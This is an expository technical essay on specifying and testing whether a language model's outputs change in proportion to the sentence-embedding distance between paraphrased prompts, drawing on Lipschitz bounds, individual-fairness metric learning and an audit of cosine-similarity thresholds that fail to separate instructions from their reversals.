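# Bounding a language model's output change by sentence-embedding distance

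## The requirement and its parts

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible reply. "What is the boiling point of water at sea level?" and "How hot does water get before it boils on the coast?" ask for the same fact, so a dependable model should treat them alike. Testing or proving that it does requires a precise requirement. One proposal, graded invariance, is that the model's output may change by at most a constant times the distance between two prompts. A second model, a sentence encoder, turns each prompt into a vector, and the distance is measured between the vectors.

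### The yes-or-no specification

A simpler form of the requirement is that if x and y are paraphrases, the outputs on x and y agree. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models on self-consistency, states that semantically equivalent inputs should produce equivalent outputs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a model's confidence estimates to be exactly equal for equivalent prompts, and then measures how much the estimates differ between pairs of paraphrases.

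Models do fail to meet this requirement. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, had GPT-4.1-mini reword them, and gave every version to 13 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. They switched off random sampling so that only the wording could explain a change. Average accuracy typically changed by only 0 to 5 percentage points, but for up to 23% of the questions, the answer to the original wording was graded differently (correct or incorrect) from the majority of answers to the paraphrases. Up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained both correct and incorrect answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that, across 262 paraphrased prompts, four newer models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they made a certain kind of choice. This doesn't show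 that those models meet the requirement, which applies to each pair of prompts, because individual answers can change in both directions while the overall rate stays the same.

A single reply, such as "100 °C", cannot show whether the model complies with the paraphrase specification. A model that replies "90 °C" to every wording complies, because the specification requires the replies to agree, not to be true. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of requirements that relate several runs of one system. Every violation of a k-safety hyperproperty shows up in at most k finite runs, and no additional runs can repair it. For k = 2, the paper cites Terauchi and Aiken's informal description, a "property that can be refuted by observing two finite traces", where a trace is the record of one run. The paraphrase specification is a 2-safety property in this sense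 because a single pair of paraphrases with different outputs refutes it.

The requirement is closely related to observational determinism in computer security, which says that any two runs starting in states indistinguishable to a user without clearance must remain indistinguishable to that user. Replacing "indistinguishable starting states" with "paraphrases" gives the specification above. One way to prove such a property is to run two copies of the system side by side and prove an ordinary one-run property of the combined system. Boetius and Leue (2023) apply this method to neural networks in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*. They join copies of the network to one small auxiliary network that generates the pairs of inputs and another that checks the outputs, but they leave experiments for later. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks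 with Confidence* (2024) reports an implemented verifier for properties of this type and tests it on public benchmarks. For language models, the "output" of a run has to mean the whole distribution of replies, because a sampled reply is only a single draw from it. Two sampled replies that differ therefore do not, by themselves, show that a model violates the requirement.

The condition is harder to specify, because "paraphrase" has no formal definition like the one observational determinism provides for "indistinguishable". Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, call paraphrasing an ill-defined task and collect definitions ranging from conveying the same meaning in different words to talking about the same situation in a different way. They sort 25 paraphrasing tasks into those that require equivalence and those that require only similarity. The similarity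 group includes adapting a text to a new audience, for example by changing a dollar for a pound of rice to one euro fifty for half a kilo. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, define prompts as "intent-aligned" if they share an underlying goal, intent or meaning, which a person can judge but a program cannot look up.

Two-way entailment is probably the best formal definition of equivalence. Under it, x and y are equivalent if each can be inferred from the other. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) lists it among several rival definitions, but starts from a looser one, approximate equivalence. In practice, a trained classifier judges whether entailment holds, and someone has to choose a cut-off for its score. Faghih and colleagues chose 0.75 and added a language model as a second judge. This works well for short questions, where human annotators who checked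 about 1,250 of the resulting pairs agreed in 92 to 98% of cases.

People who rate equivalence on a scale use the middle of it. *PARADE* (2020), a dataset of paraphrases from computer science, had annotators grade pairs from 0 to 3, then counted 2 and 3 as paraphrases and the rest as non-paraphrases. Agreement between annotators and the final labels, corrected for chance, averaged 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), annotators compared reworded instructions for models that grade other models' answers, and rated the instructions' equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. Any cut-off for equivalence would give opposite labels to some pairs that raters can barely tell apart.

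### Ten small rewordings

A cut-off also causes a logical problem. Suppose a writer rewords a prompt x₀ ten times in a row, producing x₁ to x₁₀, and each change is so slight that any judge would call the new version equivalent to the previous one. The specification then requires M(x₀) = M(x₁), M(x₁) = M(x₂), and so on up to M(x₉) = M(x₁₀), where M(x) is the model's output on x. Since equality is transitive, M(x₀) = M(x₁₀), however much the meaning has changed along the way. The argument holds even if paraphrase is not transitive, because it uses only the transitivity of "same output". Boetius and Leue make the same point about geometric inputs, where a classifier that must give one class throughout every small ball around every point must give one class everywhere.

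How far meaning drifts along such chains depends on which models do the rewording. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), language models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents under instructions to preserve the full meaning. Lexical and semantic similarity to the original fell quickly, and most steeply when three different models took turns. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found much less drift. Similarity to the original dropped at the first paraphrase and then mostly held. Many chains are therefore harmless, but the specification covers every pair of paraphrases, so a single chain that ends at a different question is enough to make it require something absurd.

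Graded invariance drops the condition and keeps a distance:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y) for all prompts x and y.

Here d is the input distance, D the output distance, and L the largest output change allowed per unit of input distance. Mathematicians call a function with such a bound Lipschitz continuous, and L its Lipschitz constant. If each of the ten rewordings covers a distance of 0.05 and L is 1.5, each may shift the output by up to 0.075, so the outputs at the two ends of the chain may differ by up to 0.75. The formula comes from research on fairness between individuals, which took the distance as given, but for texts someone has to construct the distance.

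### The input distance

As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes, the usual Lipschitz constant presupposes inputs made of real numbers and does not apply directly to strings of text. A sentence encoder e closes that gap by mapping a text x to a vector e(x), its sentence embedding. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, describe a widely known way to train one. They start from a pretrained language model and present sentences in batches of N pairs. The sentences of a pair, x and x⁺, belong together. With h for the embedding of x and h⁺ for that of x⁺, the training loss for pair i is

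−log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ],

where cos is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all N pairs in the batch, and τ is a fixed positive number that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls when a sentence moves closer to its own partner than to the partners of the other sentences. Training therefore pulls related texts together and pushes the rest apart.

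The embeddings depend on which sentences are paired in training. In the unsupervised version, Gao and colleagues pass the same sentence through the network twice, with different random parts of the network switched off, and treat the two slightly different vectors as a pair. In the supervised version, they pair each sentence with one that it entails and use a sentence that contradicts it as an extra example to push away. Adding the contradictions raised the encoder's score on a development set from 84.9 to 86.2.

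Two features of this procedure matter for the bound. First, the training draws together sentences when one entails the other, which is a weaker relation than equivalence. For example, "a man is playing a guitar" entails "a man is playing an instrument", but the two differ in content. Second, the score of 86.2 is a rank correlation (times 100) with human similarity ratings, so it measures how well an encoder orders sentence pairs by similarity. Graded invariance uses the actual size of the distances, and an encoder could order all pairs correctly while making some distances ten times too large.

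Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, sets out how to get from similarity to distance. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle θ between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Practitioners often use 1 − cosine and call it "cosine distance". Schubert points out that it is not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Two alternatives obey the rule. The straight-line distance between the vectors, once scaled to length 1, is √(2 − 2·cosine). The angular distance is θ itself, the length of the arc between them. Three vectors in a plane, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, are enough to show the difference:

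| Distance | 0° to 45° | 45° to 90° | Sum of both steps | 0° to 90° directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − cosine | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.586 | 1.000 |
| Straight line | 0.765 | 0.765 | 1.531 | 1.414 |
| Angle, in radians | 0.785 | 0.785 | 1.571 | 1.571 |

With 1 − cosine, a detour through a third embedding can be little more than half as long as the direct route. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) explains that any function of the angle that starts at zero and rises ever more steeply near zero breaks the triangle inequality. 1 − cosine is such a function, since for small angles it is about half the square of the angle.

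Cosine distance (1 − cosine) is a poor choice for graded invariance because many small steps add up to far less than the direct distance. Across a quarter circle, the direct distance is 1.00, but ten steps of 9 degrees, at 0.0123 each, total only 0.12, and 90 steps of one degree total 0.014. If texts exist near those intermediate points, a bound of L·(1 − cosine) on every pair forces the output to stay almost constant over the whole quarter circle, which is the chain problem again. The straight-line distance avoids this and is the default for d in what follows. The angle would also work, since it is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times the straight-line distance, so switching between them rescales L by no more than that factor.

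### The output distance and a worked example

By default, D is total variation. For two distributions P and Q over replies, this is half the sum of |P(a) − Q(a)| over all replies a, or equivalently the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of replies. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no reply in common, and it obeys the triangle inequality.

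Two wordings with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are a straight-line distance of √0.04 = 0.2 apart. With L = 1.5, their outputs may differ by at most 0.3 in total variation. So if the model gives "100 °C" a probability of 0.80 on one wording, it must give it at least 0.50 on the other. If the question has only two possible answers, the other answer becomes more likely once that probability falls below 0.50, so 0.2 is the largest distance at which the bound guarantees that an answer held with 80% confidence won't be overtaken. At a distance of about 0.67 or more, or a cosine similarity below about 0.78, L·d reaches 1 and the bound permits any output.

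The example assumes that the output is a distribution. A model that always returns its most probable reply puts probability 1 on that reply, so the total variation between two such outputs is either 0 or 1. With L = 1.5, all prompts closer than 0.67 must then get the same reply, and prompts farther apart may get any replies. This is again a yes-or-no specification, and every prompt in a chain of short steps must again get the same reply. Graded invariance avoids this problem only if outputs can shift gradually, so a tester has to look at probabilities, or at many sampled replies, rather than at one reply per prompt.

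Total variation also depends on what counts as one reply. "100 °C" and "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" are different strings, so total variation over strings treats a switch from one to the other as a complete change. Faghih and colleagues address this by mapping each reply to a label such as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses classes of equivalent replies. Both methods bring back a yes-or-no judgment of sameness, now applied to outputs. This is tolerable for short factual answers, because most people agree on when two of them match. For essays, making that judgment is not obviously easier than the problem graded invariance was meant to avoid.

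It takes less computation to compare only the distributions over the next token, the word or piece of a word with which the reply continues. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) does this with total variation. Its experiment added small random perturbations to the input vectors of 100 prompts and recorded the shift in the next-token distribution and the change in the continuation's log-likelihood. The change in log-likelihood varied only slowly with the shift, but the experiment did not test rewordings. Small shifts at each token can also add up to a large difference over a long reply.

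Some papers use other measures. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) proves a bound on Kullback–Leibler divergence for models whose raw scores before normalisation vary smoothly with the embedding of the context. The divergence between two next-word distributions is at most 2L times the embedding distance plus 4ε, where L and ε describe the smoothness of the raw scores. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts draws from another; it has no upper limit and does not obey the triangle inequality. A bound on it implies a bound on total variation by Pinsker's inequality, but a weaker one when the embedding distance is small. With the same figures as above (0.2, 1.5 and ε = 0), the divergence is at most 0.6 and the total variation at most 0.55, rather than 0.30.

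Chatterjee and colleagues measure how much the log-probability of a model's response changes when its prompt is replaced by another with the same intent. They divide each change by the length of the response and average the results over a set of such prompts. The score reflects changes in the model's confidence even if the text of the reply stays the same. It also weights changes differently from total variation. For a one-token reply, a fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 scores 0.69, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.50 scores 0.47. The score doesn't account for the distance between prompts, so it allows as much output change for a spelling error as for a complete rewrite. Their results suggest that this omission matters. On multiple-choice questions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.135 under paraphrasing and 0.809 under changes of prompt template. On open-ended requests the order reversed,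 with 0.66 for paraphrases and 0.164 for templates.

### Global, local and threshold forms

The requirement above is global because it covers every pair of prompts. A local version fixes one prompt x₀ and requires D(M(x₀), M(y)) ≤ L·d(x₀, y) for every y, or for every y within some radius. Local versions are easier to check. As Boetius and Leue explain for classifiers, the output on the fixed input serves as a reference, so each further input needs only one run. However, a local guarantee holds only around prompts chosen as centres. It is also weak for two nearby prompts when neither is the centre. If y and z each lie at distance 0.2 from x₀, a local bound with L = 1.5 lets the outputs on y and z differ by 0.6, even if y and z are nearly the same text.

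The threshold form uses two numbers, a radius δ and a tolerance ε, and requires D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ ε whenever d(x, y) ≤ δ. Graded invariance with constant L implies the threshold form for every radius δ, with ε = L·δ. The threshold form does not imply graded invariance, because a model that satisfies it with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.3 may still change its output by the full 0.3 between two prompts at distance 0.001. It also doesn't directly limit the change between prompts farther apart than 0.2. When ε = 0, the threshold form becomes the yes-or-no specification, with "within distance δ" in place of "paraphrase".

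Measured outputs call for one more term. A tester who cannot read the model's probabilities has to estimate them from samples, and the estimates are noisy. With 100 sampled replies per prompt, an answer whose true probability is 0.80 has a standard error of 0.04, and the gap between two independent estimates has one of nearly 0.06. Running the identical prompt twice would usually produce some gap, although the bound at distance zero permits none. The practical form is therefore

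D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y) + η,

with a slack η that shrinks as the number of samples grows. This differs from the 4ε in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, which allows for roughness in the model itself and would remain after any amount of sampling. A generous η has a cost, since it excuses real jumps of that size between prompts that are almost identical.

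### What the size of L decides

Two texts with the same embedding are at distance zero, so without slack the language model must give them identical outputs. The model therefore has to ignore whatever the encoder discards. For example, if an encoder reads only the first few hundred words of its input, two long prompts that differ only in a final instruction have the same embedding, and graded invariance requires the model to disregard that instruction.

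If all embeddings are distinct, every model meets the requirement on any finite set of texts for some L. The largest value of D(M(x), M(y))/d(x, y) over all pairs of different texts is such an L. Since total variation never exceeds 1, this value is at most 1 divided by the smallest distance in the set. If no two texts are closer than 0.01, then L = 100 works for every model. The same argument covers all possible prompts, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length accepts only finitely many. Calling a model Lipschitz is therefore uninformative without a value for the constant. Boetius and Leue make much the same point about neural networks in general, noting that many architectures are always Lipschitz continuous and that the magnitude of the constant is what matters.

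Measuring ratios on a sample of prompts gives a lower bound on L but no upper bound, because a pair outside the sample could have a higher ratio. Such measurements can still be useful for comparing models. In *Task Facet Learning*, Juneja, Jajoo and colleagues (2024) measured how much the loss on a set of test questions changes per unit of change in the prompt, and found the ratio more stable for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5.

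L cannot be arbitrarily small, because different questions need different answers. Suppose an encoder places "What is the capital of Austria?" and "What is the capital of Australia?" at a distance of 0.2. A model that answers both correctly and with full confidence has a total variation of 1 between its outputs, so L must be at least 5. But with L = 5, the bound is vacuous for a harmless rewording at the same distance. A single constant can serve both cases only if the encoder places rewordings of one question much closer together than questions with different answers. This condition is hardest to meet for reversals, such as adding a "not" while leaving nearly every other word in place. Anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into few directions, also shrinks the distances between unrelated texts and so changes what any given L permits.

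## Individual fairness: the same bound with a metric taken as given

Graded invariance comes from research on fair classification. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) wanted to prevent lenders, advertisers and universities from discriminating between people who are alike in every respect that matters to a decision. In one example, an advertising network sorts website visitors into market segments, and a credit card company uses these segments to decide which card to offer. Dwork and colleagues require that similar people be treated similarly, and they assume that someone supplies a measure of how similar two people are for the decision in question.

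### The definition, and why outputs are distributions

Let V be the set of people, A the set of possible outcomes, and M(x) the probability distribution over outcomes that a classifier assigns to person x. The classifier has the (D, d)-Lipschitz property if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y in V.

This is graded invariance with L = 1, because d already sets the scale. If two applicants are at distance 0.3 and D is total variation, their chances of any outcome may differ by at most 0.3. Whoever sets the metric therefore also decides how much difference in treatment a given dissimilarity justifies. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) separates the two decisions by asking people which pairs deserve comparable scores and, separately, how large a gap is acceptable. Shah notes that making the acceptable gap proportional to distance is a modelling assumption that goes beyond those answers.

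The classifier has to be random for the same reason that a language model's output has to be a distribution. If a chain of similar applicants links the strongest to the weakest, a bank that approves or rejects each applicant with certainty must approve everyone or no one. A random classifier can lower the chance of approval gradually. With eleven applicants in a row, each 0.1 from the next, the chance can fall from 1 to 0 in ten steps. However, two applicants with the same chance may still get different decisions by luck.

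Dwork and colleagues also show that the property still holds after any further processing of the outcome. For language models, a bound on total variation over strings also applies to labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", because a label is a function of the string. A bound over labels does not imply one over strings, since a model can keep its accuracy constant while switching between wrong answers.

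### Minimising loss under the constraint

A classifier that ignores its input and gives everyone the same distribution satisfies the constraint under every metric. Dwork and colleagues therefore choose among the compliant classifiers by their usefulness. Let ℓ(x, a) be the loss from giving outcome a to person x, and μₓ(a) the probability of doing so. The task is to minimise the average over x of

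Σₐ μₓ(a) · ℓ(x, a),

subject to D(μₓ, μᵧ) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, with each μₓ a probability distribution. The objective is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities. With two outcomes, the constraint on a pair says that two probabilities differ by at most d(x, y), which amounts to two linear inequalities. More outcomes need extra variables but keep everything linear. The whole problem is therefore a linear program, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in the number of people and outcomes.

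Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.3, and a bank loses 1 if it rejects the first or approves the second. If it approves them with probabilities p and q, its average loss is (1 − p + q)/2. Without the constraint, the loss can be 0. With it, p − q can be at most 0.3, so the lowest possible loss is 0.35, while treating both applicants alike gives a loss of 0.5. The bank can reach the minimum with probabilities of 1 and 0.7, or with 0.3 and 0, because the constraint limits only the gap between the two applicants. A report that a model satisfies such a bound is therefore of little use without a measure of how good its outputs are.

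For an existing classifier that gives each person one score, Shah derives the smallest correction that makes the scores of a fixed pool of people satisfy the constraints. Its size is half the largest amount by which any pair's score gap exceeds the allowed gap. If two people score 0.8 and 0.3 and their scores may differ by at most 0.3, their gap of 0.5 is 0.2 too large, so the correction moves each score by 0.1.

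The linear program has a constraint for every pair of people, and Dwork and colleagues assume that V contains only real individuals, "rather than the potentially huge set of all possible encodings". A language model has to handle every prompt that someone might write, so nobody can write out the program for it. That leaves testing or proving the bound for an already trained model, a use of the metric that Dwork and colleagues also mention. Later fairness research made this easier by requiring the bound only for most sampled pairs.

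### Why the metric is the hard part

Differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics about a database without exposing anyone in it, is a special case of the same definition, with an output distance based on ratios of probabilities. Its distance between two databases is a constant times the number of records in which they differ. No such count measures how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They describe justifying the assumption that such a metric is available as one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

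If the metric puts people too close together, the classifier has to ignore differences that matter, and if it puts them too far apart, the constraint permits discrimination. In one of the paper's examples, a metric that follows credit scores places nearly all members of a minority in one cluster, far from most other people. The constraint would then allow an advertiser to drive the minority away by showing that whole cluster a hostile message.

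Comparing people's recorded attributes doesn't give a suitable metric, because how similar two people are depends on the decision. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) points out that a young, obese person and an old, fit one differ in their attributes but may have a similar risk of stroke. For a decision about pensions, the same two people are far apart. The lack of suitable metrics held individual fairness back for years. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) calls it a major obstacle to wide adoption and uses human feedback about the classifier's decisions instead of a metric.

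### Approximating the metric from an arbiter's judgments

Dwork and colleagues had asked how many questions an expert panel would have to answer to reconstruct an unknown metric. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) gives procedures for approximating one. These procedures rely on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field and can judge similarity without being able to define it. The arbiter can fairly easily say whether a is closer to b or to c, but finds it hard to give consistent numerical distances, so the procedures should rarely ask for them.

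The approximation only has to avoid overestimates. If d′ never exceeds the true metric d, then a classifier that satisfies the bound for d′ also satisfies it for d. Ilvento calls such a d′ a submetric and builds one from a single reference person r, the representative:

d′(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

This is never more than d(x, y), by the triangle inequality. To find the distances from r, the procedure sorts everyone by closeness to r, using only the easy comparisons. It then queries the numerical distances from r to the first and last people in the list. If the two distances differ by more than a chosen error α, it splits the list in half and repeats this on each half. Otherwise it gives everyone in that part of the list the same distance. For N people this takes on the order of N log N comparisons, but the number of numerical answers needed grows only with log N or 1/α, whichever is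 larger.

A single representative can greatly underestimate distances. If x and y are both 0.4 from r, the submetric puts them at distance 0, although they may be up to 0.8 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and takes the largest of their estimates. If x or y lies within γ of some representative, this estimate is at most 2γ too low, apart from rounding. A random set of representatives is enough when many people have many close neighbours. For people the arbiter has never seen, the method trains classifiers to predict whether a person is within distance t of r, for several values of t. This assumes that such classifiers can be learned from the available data.

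The main results also assume a single consistent arbiter, or several who always agree. A relaxed version lets arbiters make bounded errors and answer "too close to call". Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to policy and treats serious disagreement between them as a reason for discussion. That seems right, because averaging their judgments would hide a dispute about what counts as similar.

The idea that underestimates of distance are safe doesn't transfer well to language models. In lending, treating two different applicants alike may cost the bank money, but it doesn't violate the requirement of equal treatment. A language model that treats two different questions alike gives at least one wrong answer. Ilvento acknowledges a similar limit in fairness, where for some decisions, such as setting tax rates, treating dissimilar people differently may matter as much as treating similar people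 alike.

### Learning the metric from comparable samples

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, start from an embedding φ that someone else has trained and learn which of its directions should count. Their distance comes from

d(x, y)² = (φ(x) − φ(y))ᵀ Σ (φ(x) − φ(y)),

where the matrix Σ assigns weights to directions. Statisticians call this a Mahalanobis distance. If Σ is the identity matrix, d is the ordinary straight-line distance. If a direction has weight zero, two inputs that differ only along it are at distance zero.

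The first method, FACE, requires groups of inputs that people consider comparable, such as first names in résumé screening. It treats each embedding as the sum of a sensitive part, a relevant part and noise. The relevant part is nearly constant within a group, so subtracting the group's average leaves mostly sensitive variation. FACE finds the directions in which this remainder varies most and gives them zero weight.

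EXPLORE, the second method, needs only pairs that people have marked as comparable or not. It assumes a person calls a pair comparable with probability 2/(1 + exp(d²)), which is 1 at distance zero and about 0.54 at distance 1. It then searches for the Σ that makes the recorded answers most probable. FACE makes fuller use of large, clean groups, but EXPLORE works better when the members of a group also differ in relevant ways.

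FACE and EXPLORE were both tested on word embeddings, which are vectors for single words. FACE was given 1,200 popular baby names as one comparable group. EXPLORE was given 50,000 pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word as incomparable. With ordinary distances, tests found seven unfair associations, such as between European-American names and pleasant words. EXPLORE, and FACE with 50 directions removed, each made five of the seven statistically insignificant, while harmless associations, such as between flowers and pleasantness, remained significant. An association between gender and mathematics or the arts remained under both methods, probably because a list of names contains too little information about it.

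A second test involved predicting whether people earn more than $50,000. Training with a metric from EXPLORE raised the consistency of predictions with respect to marital status from 0.848 to 0.966 but lowered balanced accuracy from 82.9% to 79.4%.

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) learn a Mahalanobis distance from the easy comparisons alone. They allow for mistakes, which they assume experts make more often when the two distances are nearly equal. Perfect comparisons would reveal only the order of the distances, but under this assumption the frequency of errors also reveals how large the distances are. The same kind of information is needed for sentence encoders evaluated only by how they rank pairs.

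These methods suggest adapting a sentence encoder by collecting judgments on prompts from one task and reweighting the encoder's directions to match. Reweighting cannot restore a distinction that the encoder has lost, because two texts with the same embedding stay at distance zero under every Σ. The weights are also specific to one encoder because, as Shah puts it, the representation is part of the standard, and the same matrix means something else in other coordinates.

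### From people to texts

Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, applied the bound to text without needing pairs of inputs. They measure how steeply each class probability changes with each coordinate of the word vectors in a text, then average the absolute slopes, with most or all of the weight on gendered words. If the classifier satisfies a Lipschitz bound with constant L, this average cannot exceed L. A low average does not establish the bound, because it describes only small changes around one text. On two datasets, one of biographies labelled by occupation and one of toxic comments, the measure agreed significantly better with annotators' judgments of bias than an older metric did. The distance is an ordinary norm on word vectors, chosen for convenience, and human judgments were used only afterwards to check the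 measure.

In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a large language model. They tested it on MedQA, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions from medical examinations, each with five options. They embedded every question with a general-purpose Qwen3 encoder, paired it with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, and gave both questions to the model Qwen3-14B in one prompt. They instructed the model to extract the decisive clinical features, score each option, and give similar scores to similar combinations of question and option. When a question appeared in several pairs and received conflicting answers, they prompted the model again to review them. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 68% when the model answered one question at a time.

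The large gain is not evidence about the bound. The Lipschitz condition was only an instruction in the prompt. The model returned letters, and the paper does not compare score differences with distances. The new prompt also differed from the old one in several ways, so the improvement may come from the feature extraction, the second question or the review step. The paper reports that results are "not always stable".

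Two of their example pairs show how poorly the encoder's distance fits the task. The questions in the first pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, refer to the same study abstract, but one asks why a standard error is larger and the other asks which statistical test to use, so the correct answers differ. The questions in the second pair, with a similarity of 0.83, describe two car accidents and have the same correct diagnosis. In straight-line distance the pairs are 0.44 and 0.58 apart, so the pair that needs different answers is the closer one. A model that answers the first pair correctly and with full confidence needs an L of at least 2.26, which makes the bound vacuous for the second pair. Wang and colleagues list similarity metrics learned for the task under clinical supervision among their next steps.

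### Audits that use different thresholds

Even with an agreed way to measure distance, an auditor who uses a threshold has to choose its value. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that value depends on each model's own internal representation, in models that perform several prediction tasks at once. The audit subtracts the threshold δ from the gap between the outputs for two inputs, counts negative results as zero and averages over many pairs. Auditors commonly derive δ from distances in the model's representation, so a model that spreads its representations farther apart gets a larger δ.

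On intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database, tolerances derived in this way averaged between 0.275 and 0.416 for four training methods, so an output gap of 0.40 would count as a violation for one method and pass for another. The proposed alternative, fixed-δ auditing, chooses δ once per dataset and applies it to every method. On a second hospital database, eICU, this change moved one method from seventh place to first. But its score of 0.300 was close to the 0.316 of ReLiF, the method introduced in the same paper, and the scores rested on three runs. The reversal therefore shows mainly that such rankings are fragile. On images of indoor scenes, ReLiF had an average violation of 0.006, against 0.214 for the next best method under the same tolerance.

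The study did not test text or language models. Unlike graded invariance, its audit draws pairs at random and compares outputs from different tasks without checking that the two inputs are similar. The audit's δ limits the output gap, as ε does in the threshold form. The argument about comparability still applies to language models. If an auditor measures input distance in a model's own hidden states, the model's training helps set the standard that the model has to meet. Using one external encoder for all models avoids this, but auditors then need to report the encoder as well as the threshold when they publish a result.

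### One distance for many tasks

In individual fairness, the metric is defined for a particular decision, and the people affected by that decision can dispute the metric. A general-purpose encoder gives two texts the same distance whatever the task. Its training may include human judgments, for example about whether one sentence entails another, but not about which differences between texts should change an answer in medicine or law.

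In the closest pair among Wang and colleagues' examples, two patients, aged 43 and 48, develop the same liver damage after an operation under anaesthesia, and the question is what caused it. Age has no bearing on the answer, so a metric for this task should put the two texts close together. If both texts instead ended by asking whether the patient is due for routine bowel-cancer screening, which US guidelines recommend from age 45, the answer would depend on age and the metric should put them far apart. But an encoder is unlikely to move them apart, because the ending changes in the same way in both texts.

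Anyone using graded invariance for a particular task can collect judgments on pairs of prompts and compare them with the encoder's distances. The easiest pairs to start with are those a non-expert can judge, such as an instruction and its negation.

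## Reversed instructions: an audit of cosine thresholds

Some software already makes decisions by comparing sentence embeddings. A drift guard, for example, checks whether rewriting an instruction has changed its meaning. It computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, and raises an alarm if the value falls below a fixed threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tests whether such checks can tell an instruction from its reversal.

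The thresholds in use vary widely. An answer grader in the LlamaIndex framework accepts an answer at a cosine of 0.8, a filter in LangChain discards a document as redundant at 0.95, and the drift guard that Frias examined raises an alarm below 0.60. Semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer for a similar question, also compare a cosine with a threshold. A keyword search found 36 candidate checks in other software. Frias read the code of 11, and 9 of them compare a cosine with a constant, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95.

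These checks apply the condition d(x, y) ≤ δ from the threshold form of graded invariance. A cosine of 0.60 corresponds to a straight-line distance of 0.89, so the guard treats any two texts closer than that as the same instruction. If an instruction and its reversal are usually closer than 0.89, a requirement with the same δ and a small tolerance would force a language model to respond almost identically to both.

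### Why reversals stay close to the original

Replacing "withhold" with "administer" turns "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an order to give the drug. A faithful restatement, such as "Do not give trial medication to people whose chest feels tight", shares only the word "chest" with the original. Frias's explanation is that people negate a sentence, weaken it or alter a quantity by inserting or swapping a word, but restate it by choosing new words throughout. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In Frias's corpora, a natural reversal has an overlap of about 0.72 with its original, and a full restatement about 0.06.

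Replacing a word with its opposite also changes an embedding little, because opposites occur in the same contexts. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) gives the example of "happy" and "sad", which both appear near "person", "feeling" and "day". Models that learn from contexts therefore place them close together. Language models do encode the difference, since a simple classifier applied to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B recognised pairs of opposites with up to 98% accuracy. However, the model had processed both words in one prompt, whereas a sentence encoder processes each text alone.

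A harmless edit can move an embedding farther than a negation does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants, embedded with the encoder SONAR. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while a negation gave 0.98. The straight-line distances were 0.28 for the harmless edit and 0.20 for the negation.

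The difference in wording also distorts tests of encoders. These tests are commonly scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 if every opposite pair has a higher cosine than every same-meaning pair. Frias imitated the usual way of writing test pairs by comparing reversals that keep most words with restatements that keep few. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and it never exceeded 0.04. An encoder that responded only to shared words would produce the same result, so these scores don't show that encoders rank meaning backwards.

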